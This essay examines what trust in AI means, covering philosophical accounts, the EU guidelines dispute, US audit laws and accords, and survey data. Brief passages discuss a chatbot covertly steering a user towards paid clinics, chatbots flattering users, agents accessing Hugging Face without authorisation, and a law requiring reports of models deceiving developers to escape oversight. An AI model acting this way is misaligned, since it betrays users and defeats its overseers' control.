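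One worry is that an AI's maker sets its function, and the maker's purposes may differ from the user's. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis AI whose design leaves it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours. It works exactly as its designers planned. If its obligations came only from its design, it would, absurdly, be as trustworthy as a system that finds those tumours.

Simion and Kelp reply that artefacts can also have an *etiological function*, which comes from their history rather than from anyone's plans. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts did so in our ancestors, who benefited, and this helps explain why hearts still exist. Similarly, AI systems for diagnosing cancer continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours. They say that this function takes priority when it conflicts with the design. So if Omar's AI missed an ordinary tumour, it failed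 to meet an obligation, even if it worked as designed. Being predictable isn't enough to make a system trustworthy, since it could predictably miss such tumours every time.

This answers the worry about careless designers better than the worry about self-interested ones. Suppose insurers prefer a version of the AI that recommends fewer biopsies, and that this version stays on the market because it saves them money. It then survives as much because it benefits insurers as because it benefits patients. Simion and Kelp could reply that the relevant history is that of diagnostic AI as a kind, and that the kind exists because it helps patients. That seems reasonable for cancer diagnosis, whose purpose hardly anyone disputes, but the purpose of a chatbot is much harder to identify. Chatbots have a short history, and they may have lasted partly because people enjoy talking to them. If so, telling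 users what they like to hear could be part of their function.

Carter (2023) raises a related doubt in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*. He thinks the account explains cancer diagnosis elegantly, because the AI's function there is to represent something, but he doubts that it extends straightforwardly to systems with other kinds of functions. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), another response to Simion and Kelp, argues that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. However good Omar's AI was, it could have harmed him if the hospital had attached another patient's scan to his file.

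### What reliability leaves out

The radiologist may be unable to say why the AI thought the nodule was harmless, and the engineers who trained it may not know either. Durán and Pozzi compare two ways of justifying reliance on such a system. One is transparency, or finding out how the system reaches its results. They describe a tool that measures how strongly each piece of information about a person influences a program's output. In one case, a program classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. The tool showed that the main influences were his marital status, relationship and education, not his ethnicity or country of origin, as one might have suspected.

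The tool is also a program, so it could be mistaken or biased. If another tool checked it, someone would have to check that tool too, and so on. The alternative, *computational reliabilism*, avoids this regress by accepting that people cannot see everything that happens inside the system. It bases reliance on signs of reliability, including how robust the system is and how well it fits established scientific practice with computers. Such signs could give the hospital good grounds for relying on the AI even if nobody could explain its assessment of Omar's nodule.

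Durán and Pozzi don't claim that such grounds amount to trust. They think trust also needs an "extra factor", and illustrate this with a neural network that, according to a 2016 report, identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Even if that figure were right, a judge who sent people to prison because of the curve of their noses would be acting unjustly, and Durán and Pozzi say we couldn't trust the network's outputs. They add that the network isn't responsible for what it produces and has no good intentions. But that seems to be the lesser problem, since a kind and conscientious person who judged guilt by the shape of people's noses would be no better. It is wrong for anyone to use a face as evidence of a crime, which suggests that the extra factor has to do with how people design and use a system.

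Zanotti and colleagues accept that today's AI systems have no motives, but deny that a machine needs them to be trustworthy. They are responding to arguments like Ryan's, that AI can't be trustworthy because it lacks motives and goodwill. They treat trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a common core, and tie the trustworthiness of AI to the ethical choices that go into designing and using a system. Starke and colleagues instead question whether AI lacks intentions. In *Intentional machines*, their defence of trust in medical AI, they use a notion of intention weak enough that a machine might have one.

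Reading scans involves such choices, because somebody has to decide how suspicious a nodule must look before the AI flags it. A low threshold catches more cancers but sends more healthy people for biopsies. If Omar trusts the AI in something like this sense, he expects it to be accurate and also expects that whoever set the threshold gave proper weight to patients like him. If the company had set the threshold to protect a hospital's biopsy budget, it would have breached that trust, and Omar would have a complaint even if his own nodule was harmless.

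Ryan could object that Zanotti and colleagues have only given "trustworthy" a second meaning, without showing that AI is trustworthy in the original sense. That is true, but they want a word for something that "reliable" doesn't cover, and aren't trying to show that machines have motives. The face-reading network shows why such a word might be useful. They also recognise that talk of trust could encourage people to attribute human qualities to AI, and regard this mostly as a psychological problem that design advisers should take into account. A harder question for them is whether the values in a system can differ from those of the people who made it. If they can't, Omar's complaint about the threshold is a complaint about those people.

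### Choosing a meaning

For Viehoff, whether Omar trusted the AI depends partly on how we choose to define trust. He treats this as a problem in *conceptual engineering*, in which philosophers ask what a concept ought to mean, given what people need it for. He wants an account of trust to distinguish it from reliance, help explain what people do, fit how they feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. He thinks either the narrow or the broad concept would do if everybody shared it and knew how they were using it. Omar's doctor could then call the AI "reliable" or "trustworthy" without misleading him.

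People use the word "trust" differently, often without noticing. Critics of the broad concept worry that a patient who hears that an AI is trustworthy will think it cares about him. Viehoff finds such arguments inconclusive because he thinks the critics overlook the drawback of ruling out distrust along with trust.

Suppose engineers trained the AI mostly on scans of younger patients, and Omar is 71. He can say that it is unreliable for people his age, but if he says that he distrusts it, he is also making a complaint. Durán and Pozzi, following Katherine Hawley, observe that distrust carries a moral criticism that a mere lack of trust does not. Viehoff also suggests that talking about trust in technology could help shape norms about who is responsible when it fails.

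The point about distrust is a good one, since people often say that they distrust AI and seem to make sense. It is less decisive if Omar can direct the same complaint at the engineers who chose the scans. The danger that the critics describe also varies by product. A program that marks nodules on a scan gives no sign of caring about anybody, so a patient who says he trusts it probably won't mislead himself. A chatbot that says it is sorry to hear about his cough can seem to care, so he is more likely to mislead himself by saying he trusts it. The broad concept may therefore be safer for the AI that read Omar's scan than for the chatbot he asks about it afterwards.

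In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) finds it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate was still going on at the end of 2025. He sees no consensus among philosophers and cites systematic reviews that found no consistent and methodologically robust body of experimental evidence. Five years earlier, he had co-written the layered account of trust. He now gives trust a smaller role and begins with what people should want from relying on an AI. Their reliance should be appropriate, efficient and responsive to what the system can do. For decisions, appropriate reliance means that the person and the AI perform well as a team.

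In Ferrario's framework, trust measures how efficient someone's appropriate reliance on a system is. It is high when they need to do little monitoring or are very confident that the system is reliable. Suppose one hospital has two radiologists reread every scan, while another has two radiologists reread one scan in fifty. If the AI is good enough to justify both practices, the second hospital trusts it more, and a researcher could estimate by how much. If the AI then misses a patient's tumour, we can ask whether the hospital relied on it more than its capabilities justified, without needing the idea of betrayal.

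Ferrario accepts that wherever there is reliance there is also trust, but this is hard to believe of some patients. Omar might think the AI is probably useless but act on its reading because he can't afford a second opinion. Since he doesn't monitor the AI, his trust would even count as high on a crude version of the measure. Ferrario can avoid that result because he ties high trust to reliance that is appropriate and efficient, and Omar's may be neither. But then the measure captures how well the arrangement works, and very little about Omar's state of mind.

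Ferrario would probably not mind, because he deliberately separates trust in AI from expectations of goodwill. He predicts that some scholars will always want a more human notion of trust, especially now that language models can be persuasive. He also suggests that reliance may eventually have to replace trust as the main concept for dealings with AI, which brings him surprisingly close to Ryan's preference for speaking of reliable AI. They still disagree about whether Omar trusted the system that read his scan, but both would tell the hospital to find out how often the system misses tumours.

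## The view that trust belongs to the makers and institutions

Unlike the hospital, Omar can't count the tumours its AI misses. He has to rely on the hospital to have counted them, on the company that built the AI to have reported its own tests honestly, and on a regulator to notice if either didn't. Some philosophers think that when Omar says he trusts the AI, he is actually trusting these people and organisations.

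Freiman describes a strong and a weak version of this view. In the strong version, the reductive account, "I trust the AI" is a loose way of saying that I trust people and institutions, just as someone who trusts a bridge really trusts its builders and maintainers. In the weak version, Omar can trust the AI itself, but on a closer look he also trusts the people behind it.

### Friends and services

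In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes *interpersonal trust* from *social trust*. Interpersonal trust is trust in someone's intentions, and it comes from morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably, and it depends mainly on laws and security technology. To get a package across town, you can ask a friend you trust because of what you know about her, or you can pay the Post Office without knowing anything about the clerk. Similarly, Schneier eats in restaurants without trusting the cooks, because he trusts the health codes they work under.

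Social trust can cover far more people than friendship can, which is why strangers can borrow money from a bank. Schneier thinks it also has drawbacks, because a system of rules takes little account of context and can have prejudices built into it.

Schneier says social trust amounts to no more than reliability and predictability, which makes it look a lot like what Ryan calls reliance. But the predictability comes partly from the threat of punishment, which plays no part in relying on a rope. A restaurant kitchen, for example, is safe partly because somebody can punish the owner if it isn't.

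Schneier worries that people confuse the two kinds of trust because they use one word for both. They come to think of companies as friends, and companies encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts. He expects the mistake to be worse with AI, because an AI assistant talks like a person and people tend to assume that things are the same inside as they are on the surface. He adds that companies chose to make their assistants seem human when they could have made them look more like search engines.

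This is a prediction about users, and Schneier offers no data on how many of them make the mistake. They may not make it in the form he describes, since any mistake may be in how they behave rather than in what they believe. If someone asked Ruth what her chatbot was, she would probably say that it was a company's product, but she might then tell it things she would otherwise tell only a close friend.

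### The conflict of interest

Suppose Ruth's calf was only strained, and she asks the chatbot to find her a physiotherapist. It has information about where she lives, what she can afford, how much she worries about her health and how much she hates arguing about bills. A good human assistant would use all of this on her behalf. But if clinics paid for referrals, the company that runs the chatbot could use the same information to send her to the most expensive clinic she would accept without complaining. The more information the chatbot has about her, the better it can serve either her or the company. Schneier calls an assistant like this a double agent, because it seems to work for the user while secretly also working for its owner.

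Ruth would find this hard to detect. The clinic might be decent, and everything the chatbot told her about it might be true. Her months of good experience wouldn't help much either, because on most questions the company's interests match hers. Good answers keep her coming back, and the company had nothing to gain from being wrong about her calf. Those months are therefore poor evidence of how the chatbot will behave when their interests conflict.

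Schneier doesn't show that any AI company has taken payments of this kind. He bases his argument on search engines, social media feeds and online shops, where companies already sell prominent placement, and on the pressure on companies to make a profit. The comparison is reasonable, but the size of the conflict of interest must depend on how a company earns its money. A company funded by subscriptions has less reason to steer Ruth towards a particular clinic, although it still has a reason to keep her subscribing.

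Human professionals have conflicts of interest too. A surgeon, for example, may earn more by operating. Schneier points out that the law already deals with this by making doctors, lawyers and accountants *fiduciaries*, who have a legal duty to act in their clients' best interests. He wants a similar duty for companies that hold people's data. He also wants universities, non-profit groups or governments to build *public models* that would be politically accountable. He thinks laws should regulate the companies and not the AI, because for the near future a human is always responsible for what an AI does.

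A fiduciary duty would fit Ruth's case well, because a company that took a commission for sending her to a worse clinic would be breaking it. To enforce the duty, somebody would still have to find out about the commission.

### The dispute over "trustworthy AI"

If people are really trusting companies, calling the companies' products trustworthy may benefit the companies more than their customers. Metzinger, who called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", made this complaint about guidelines he had helped to write.

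The European Commission set up a group of 52 experts in June 2018, and the group published its guidelines the following April. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) summarises them as saying that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) explains that the group started from four ethical principles, derived seven requirements from them, such as human oversight and accountability, and then wrote a list of practical questions for developers. Smuha coordinated the group, so she had a stake in the work she was defending.

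Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reprints parts of the newspaper article in which Metzinger attacked the guidelines. He argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company or government with robust AI would do wrong more effectively. He therefore saw talk of trustworthy AI as a way of developing future markets, with ethics as decoration. He also said that the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject. Times Higher Education reported that he used *ethics washing* to mean cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation.

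His main evidence was what happened to the "red lines". Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to list things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included researching autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and using AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then got the term "red lines" removed from the document. Of the group's 52 experts, 23 worked for companies and only four specialised in ethics. In November 2018, the group had also interrupted its discussion of possible laws because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time.

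Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so anyone who wanted binding ones should complain to the Commission. The guidelines state that they do not replace regulation. In June 2019 the same group recommended that the EU explore binding rules, including mandatory oversight before companies deploy systems that could seriously affect people's lives. No member used their right to publish a dissent.

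She also says that members often didn't divide by whom they represented on the most controversial points. Klöver and Fanta's account supports her on one of these, reporting that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if a section on long-term risks stayed in. But the same account blames industry for the loss of the red lines.

Metzinger overstated that loss when he said that no non-negotiable principles remained. Smuha quotes a passage from the final text saying that some rights are absolute, and that developers should not go ahead with a system in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off can be found. But a company can agree that human dignity is absolute and still deny that its face scanner violates it, whereas a list of forbidden uses would have been harder to dispute.

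If the aim was to prevent legislation altogether, it failed. Freiman notes that the EU built on the idea of trustworthy AI in the law it proposed in 2021, which came into force in 2024. The guidelines may have delayed that law, but the dates alone don't show whether they did.

Smuha responds to the charge of conceptual nonsense by pointing out that the group revised its text. In the final guidelines, "trustworthy AI" refers to the whole socio-technical system, including the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use the technology. This definition matches much of what Metzinger said about where trust belongs, but it leaves the label ambiguous. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, found that AI guidelines lump together trust between people, trust in institutions and trust in technology. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, expects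 this to cause misunderstandings. A developer may call an AI trustworthy because the whole process behind it meets certain standards, while a user takes the word to mean that the AI itself is honest. An official label could therefore encourage the confusion that worries Schneier.

Gießler, Spielkamp and colleagues, in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, asked what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical". One possible answer is that somebody takes responsibility for the system. Freiman describes a demanding version of this answer by Rieder, Simon and Wong. They think an AI system can be trustworthy if we count the people responsible as part of it, and if those people disclose its goals, including any financial interests. They are sceptical of "trustworthy AI" as a ready-made brand. But if a label required such disclosure, Ruth would at least know whether clinics were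 paying for referrals.

### Audits, evaluators and promises

Restaurant customers can ignore the cook's character because inspectors check kitchens. The United States is only beginning to develop an equivalent for AI companies.

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The strictest requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, these companies must publish a framework describing how they measure and limit catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs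 Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) reports that the audit reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and that the public gets a redacted summary.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company with these duties, a first fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

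The auditor will compare the company's conduct with a framework that the company wrote. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a related objection from the industry group TechNet, that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the audits. He may be right, but that doesn't settle what standard they should use.

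The audits also concern catastrophes. Legislators heard evidence that some models could help people build biological weapons, and an audit could give Ruth some reason to think that her chatbot's maker takes such dangers seriously. But she wouldn't learn from it whether the chatbot can recognise the signs of a blood clot or whether anyone pays for its recommendations.

Unlike auditors, outside evaluators test the model itself. The Illinois law requires companies to explain how they use independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and to judge whether their safeguards work. Evaluators could learn more if they worked alongside the company's staff and had regular access to unreleased models. They might see tests that went badly, or warnings that managers overruled, which an annual auditor could miss. But where the arrangement is voluntary, the company can choose the evaluators and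 limit what they see or publish. If a model fails their tests, evaluators can warn the company, but they can't stop a release unless the company or the law has given them that power. Evaluators who want to keep their access may also hesitate to embarrass the company.

The third possible basis for trust is a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of checks. Companies will monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and an internal team will verify that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will assess the controls, and an independent board committee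 will review the findings and enforce any fixes. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

A company that breaks the accord faces no formal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A restaurant under a similar accord would hire its own inspector, and its own directors would decide whether to close the kitchen. This is still better than nothing, because directors who have read a bad audit report can't later claim they didn't know about the problems. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating whether leading AI companies have used unfair or deceptive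 practices, and it might take an interest in a company that ignored its public promise.

### Trusting the maker without trusting the system

Even strict inspections would leave problems for the view that trust in AI belongs to the people behind it. One is that there may be too many of these people. A start-up might sell Ruth a chatbot that uses a model trained by another company and a list of clinics supplied by a third. In 2019, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC asked who is responsible if several companies are involved and something goes wrong. Another problem, which Isaac describes, is that if people are responsible only for what they directly control, there may be nobody responsible for the output of an autonomous system.

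Freiman reports a reply by Joanna Bryson, who thinks we should hold people to account instead of trusting AI. She argues that institutions are also complex and autonomous, but we can hold them to account because they often keep records of who did what and why. When a self-driving car crashes, the company that built it is held responsible. Investigators could likewise find the responsible party after Ruth had come to harm, but this doesn't show that she trusted that party beforehand, since she may never have heard of the company that trained the model.

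Schneier could reply that social trust normally works this way, since he trusts the banking system when he uses a cash machine but can't describe it. That is a good reply, but it shifts the trust from the makers to the rules they work under, and many of those rules are new or voluntary for AI.

Another problem is that the makers don't fully know what their models will do. Jon Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) that companies "seem unable to reliably predict or control the systems' behavior". In July 2026 many AI agents accessed the online platform Hugging Face without authorisation. Illinois legislators evidently expect more surprises, because they will require developers to report any case in which a model deceives its developer outside a controlled test to escape oversight, and so makes a catastrophe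 materially more likely.

A company might therefore sincerely promise that its assistant won't manipulate Ruth, and turn out to be wrong. Schneier may be right that some human is always responsible, but that person may not be able to vouch for the AI. Similarly, you can trust your neighbour to keep her dog on a lead and to pay if it bites you, without trusting the dog.

A well-meaning company can also release an unreliable system. A defender of the view could answer that a trustworthy maker must also be competent, which rules out careless companies. But even a careful and honest company may not foresee how its AI will perform after a hospital replaces its scanners. Metzinger's example is the reverse case, a bad company with good technology. So Omar needs evidence about both the system and its makers.

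People's attitudes don't closely match this view either. In *Conditional Values*, a preprint on public attitudes to AI, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) argue that trust in a system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in regulators are not interchangeable. Some people may welcome AI because they think institutions will govern it well, and others because they distrust the humans it might replace. They cite research on content moderation finding that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI, though their own data, from 40,960 people in 24 country samples, can't show how common either reason is. But someone who turns to a machine because she distrusts people doesn't seem to be trusting the people behind it. Surveys also suggest that people trust the tool more than the company. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users wanted that model back and were not consoled by a newer one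 from the same company.

These cases count against the strong version of the view, in which trust in an AI is always really trust in its makers, but not against the weak version as a claim about what people *should* consider. Ruth can trust her chatbot while distrusting the company that runs it, but the company can change the chatbot overnight, so her trust is safe only while the company has a reason not to abuse it.

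## Whether people trust particular AI systems more than AI in general

Polls suggest that Ruth is fairly typical. In May 2026 the research company Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults how much they trust AI in general, and 63% said "a little" or "not at all". Yet *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives ChatGPT a *net trust* score of +18 in the United States, which is the percentage of adults who trust it minus the percentage who distrust it. AI in general would score −26 on the same measure, because only 37% trust it "a lot" or "some". Much of this 44-point gap may come from how Morning Consult asked the questions.

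### The Gemini comparison

Google's chatbot Gemini is a better example than ChatGPT because Laughlin gives the full range of answers for Gemini but only a net score for ChatGPT. Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing" and lets them answer that they don't know or have no opinion. Its results for AI in general list no such answers.

| | Trust | Distrust | Don't know or no opinion |
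|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 37% | 63% | none reported |
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% |

"Trust" here combines the answers "a lot" and "some". "Distrust" combines "not much" and "not at all" for the brands, but "a little" and "not at all" for AI in general.

Almost exactly as many people trust Gemini as trust AI in general. Gemini has a much better net score only because far fewer people distrust it, and nearly half of the respondents had no opinion about it. We can't simply subtract one net score from the other, because we don't know how those people would have answered if forced to choose.

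If Morning Consult had made the people with no opinion of Gemini choose, and they had all chosen distrust, 62% would distrust Gemini, and the gap between trust in Gemini and trust in AI in general would almost vanish. If they had split like the people with an opinion (38% trust, 15% distrust), about 72% would trust Gemini, 35 points more than trust AI in general. The truth is probably in between. Laughlin reports that "no opinion" answers about any given brand are roughly 20 points more common among people who don't use AI. Those people are probably warier of AI than its users are, so splitting them in the same proportion would overstate trust in Gemini.

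Knowing an AI system may not be enough to make people trust it. Fewer people lack an opinion about Meta AI, which Laughlin attributes to the prominence of Facebook and Meta. The same share of people trust it as trust Gemini, but twice as many distrust it.

The 63% figure is also hard to interpret because it includes the 27% who trust AI "a little", which could be a sensible answer from someone who would ask AI for a recipe but not for legal advice. Morning Consult also asked the same people to choose between statements about how many tasks AI can be trusted with. 11% said most tasks, 24% said many and 29% said only select ones, so 64% were willing to trust it with something. Another 21% said that it can't be trusted for most tasks and that people should avoid it, and 16% didn't know. On the simpler question, 36% had said they didn't trust AI at all, so some of them evidently chose a milder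 statement here or said they didn't know.

The two sets of figures also come from different samples. One sample answered the general question on a single day in May, while the brand figures come from continuous tracking in March and April.

One way to avoid these problems is to compare each question's results with its own earlier ones. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the share of Americans who trust AI "a lot" or "some" fell from 44% to 37%. In the year to April 2026, Gemini's net trust rose by 6 points, while ChatGPT's fell by 1.4. The periods don't match exactly, but they overlap enough to suggest that trust in one system can grow while trust in AI as a whole declines. Most leading brands moved in the same direction as AI in general, though, with seven of the top ten losing net trust over the year.

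These results are also American. Net trust in ChatGPT ranges from +80 in Nigeria to +3 in Canada, and the gap between trust in particular AI systems and trust in AI in general may vary as much between countries.

### Other ways of being specific

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford also asks about named systems, and its figures look much lower. In its *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, an average of 29% of people said they trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini, and 12% each trusted Copilot and Meta AI. Most other systems were below 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them. These low shares alone don't show that people trust particular systems less than AI in general, because a system can be trusted by few people and distrusted by even fewer if enough people have no view of it. In most of the countries surveyed, with the United Kingdom the exception, more people trusted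 ChatGPT than distrusted it.

People who have used a system for a particular purpose are more positive. For the 2026 edition, the polling firm YouGov questioned 18,921 people in nine countries. *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), an article on the Portuguese news site ECO, reports that only 8% used AI to get news, but 72% of those users said they trusted the answers. People who don't trust the answers have presumably stopped using AI for news or never started, so this figure doesn't show how much use increases trust.

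The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports a lower figure for similar people from another Reuters Institute survey the same year, in which 44% of active users trusted AI-generated news. The surveys covered different countries, which could explain some of the difference. But users can also trust the answers they get, having chosen the questions and perhaps checked a few replies, while doubting AI-generated news in general. In the nine-country survey, most users trusted AI with the news, but only 12% of all respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. C5N's *Argentina lidera el uso semanal de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) adds that this figure rose to 19% if a human supervised, and that 67% were comfortable with news made entirely by a journalist.

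Researchers can also ask about a type of application, which is narrower than AI but broader than one product. The University of Melbourne and KPMG did this in a global survey of 48,340 people. According to Everett and colleagues, almost half of the respondents were willing to trust AI overall, and they trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. Whether a more specific question gets a more trusting answer therefore depends on the application it names. Ruth's chatbot is generative AI, but she used it for healthcare when she asked about her calf, so she might have answered differently under each description.

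### Tools and makers, oneself and society

Reports on public trust often conflate three contrasts, although evidence for one is not evidence for the others. People may trust a particular system more than AI as a whole, trust a tool more than the company that makes it, or expect AI to be better for themselves than for society.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has compared trust in AI tools with trust in their makers in its Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust AI companies. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the same pattern in three separate rounds of about 1,000 people each.

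However, CIP asked whether people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, but whether they trusted companies to do what is right. Some of the 21 points could come from this difference in wording. Someone might think a company serves its customers well but treats other people badly, for instance by training its models on authors' books without permission. She might then trust the chatbot and distrust the company, even if she thought both treated her equally well. The chatbot question was also about chatbots in general, so it can't show whether people trust their own chatbot more than others.

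Morning Consult's brand question allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same wording for products and companies. ChatGPT still has a higher net score (+18) than OpenAI, the company that makes it (+9, or 32 minus 23). But 44% of Americans have no opinion about OpenAI, which limits how far its score can be from zero. If many more people have a view of ChatGPT, its higher score might partly reflect how well known it is.

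The best data on how people expect AI to affect them, compared with society, come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 American adults what effect they expected AI to have over the next 20 years. Of these, 40% expected a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one. The same people answered both questions with the same options, including "not sure", so wording explains little of this gap.

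But Pew asked about harm and benefit, not trust. Ruth could trust everything her chatbot tells her about calves and still expect her sister to lose her job to AI. The results also don't show that Americans welcome AI into their own lives. They are less pessimistic about its effect on themselves, but more of them still expect it to harm them than to help them.

Polls on jobs seem to show a bigger contrast, though the answers are consistent. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, in which 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers feared that it could make their own job obsolete. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but most workers would keep theirs.

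People aren't always more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. Morning Consult asked Americans what effect they expected AI to have over the next five years, and subtracted the negative answers from the positive ones. Daily life scored +7 and privacy −24, which fits the usual pattern of greater optimism about personal matters if people think of privacy as a public matter. But "job opportunities for people like you" scored −8, slightly worse than the American economy as a whole, at −5.

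### What the word "AI" adds

A question about trust in AI has to include the word "AI", which a question about Gemini can leave out. If the word itself makes people more suspicious, they could report less trust in Gemini when it is described as "AI" than when only its name is used.

Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes an experiment that comes close to testing whether people trust particular AI systems more than AI in general. From a panel designed to represent American adults, the researchers randomly assigned 744 people to read newspaper excerpts about advances in AI and 747 to read about advances that did not involve AI. Both groups read about linguistics, medicine and personal relationships. The people who read about AI trusted the developments much less. The difference was greatest for relationships and smallest for medicine, and it didn't depend on how much the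 participants already knew about AI or science.

The excerpts differed in much more than whether they mentioned AI. For linguistics, one group read about ChatGPT and the other read about how babies learn a language. Readers might well be more suspicious of a new commercial product than of a finding about babies, even if the product weren't called AI. To isolate the effect of the word "AI", researchers would have to give everyone the same description of the same system, calling it "AI" for half of them and "a computer program" for the rest.

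The researchers also measured how well people understood the developments, how useful they thought them for society, and how they felt about them. Together these factors accounted for 90% of the trust gap in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in linguistics. The most important factor in medicine was that people felt less excited about AI. In dating it was that they saw less benefit to society, and in linguistics it was fear. These are statistical associations, so distrust may have made people fearful or unexcited, rather than resulting from those feelings. Still, the differences between fields are evidence against the idea that people react to "AI" in one standard way.

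The word "AI" covers many different systems. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint on 20 of them, in which people's trust in Google Maps depended more on how well they thought it performed, while their trust in autonomous killer drones depended more on whether they thought the drones were moral. Two people who say they distrust AI may therefore be thinking of different systems and judging them on different qualities.

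### Asking the same people twice

A simple study could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would ask regular users of a chatbot the same question about how much they trust it and how much they trust AI in general, varying the order and offering "no opinion" both times. None of the surveys above did this. Pew asked the same people two matching questions, but not about trust. Morning Consult asked about trust in both AI and Gemini, but with different wording and different samples.

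*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer, although it was mainly about chatbots with adjustable personalities. The researchers recruited 60 people online and measured their general trust in AI with a slightly modified version of a standard questionnaire. Each participant then had three short conversations with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and how to lead a difficult team. Participants could use sliders to change the chatbot's personality, for example by making it more engaging or less subservient. At the end, they filled in the original questionnaire about this chatbot.

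The 60 participants' average trust score was 3.57 for AI in general and 3.85 for the chatbot. The difference of 0.28 is about half the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much participants differed from one another. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.15 to 0.40, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Because the questions matched and the same people answered them, this is better evidence of a real gap than the polls are. However, the participants rated AI in general only before the conversations. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues reasonably conclude that using the chatbot increased trust, but an hour of friendly conversation might have raised trust in AI as a whole just as much. A second rating of AI in general at the end would have tested this.

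The participants had used the study's chatbot for only an hour, and its advice was about a sandwich, so nothing serious depended on it. But they had just adjusted its personality to their liking, more precisely than most users can. It is hard to say whether the gap would be larger or smaller for a chatbot that someone had used for months. All but one of the participants had used AI chatbots before, so the study provides very little evidence about people who avoid them.

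### What people say and what they do

All of these figures rely on self-reported trust, which may not reflect how people respond to AI. For example, in the cross-cultural study of moral advice that Everett and colleagues cite, people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about as much in response to either.

But they may have been responding to the arguments rather than the adviser. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested this with a dilemma about whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgements even when it gave no argument. That looks more like trust in the source, although hearing an opinion from any source might have had some effect.

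*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports a different result. AI recommendations with reasons changed people's moral decisions about as much as a human majority did, but participants who saw only the AI's answers mostly kept their own opinions. Those given reasons seemed to have changed their minds sincerely, whereas those facing a human majority seemed to be trying to fit in. These results suggest that people were responding mainly to the AI's reasons. It remains unclear from the two studies how much an AI influences people when it gives no reasons.

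*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* cites 2023 research in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its effect on them. If this is common, people could honestly tell a pollster that they don't trust AI while following its advice more than they realize.

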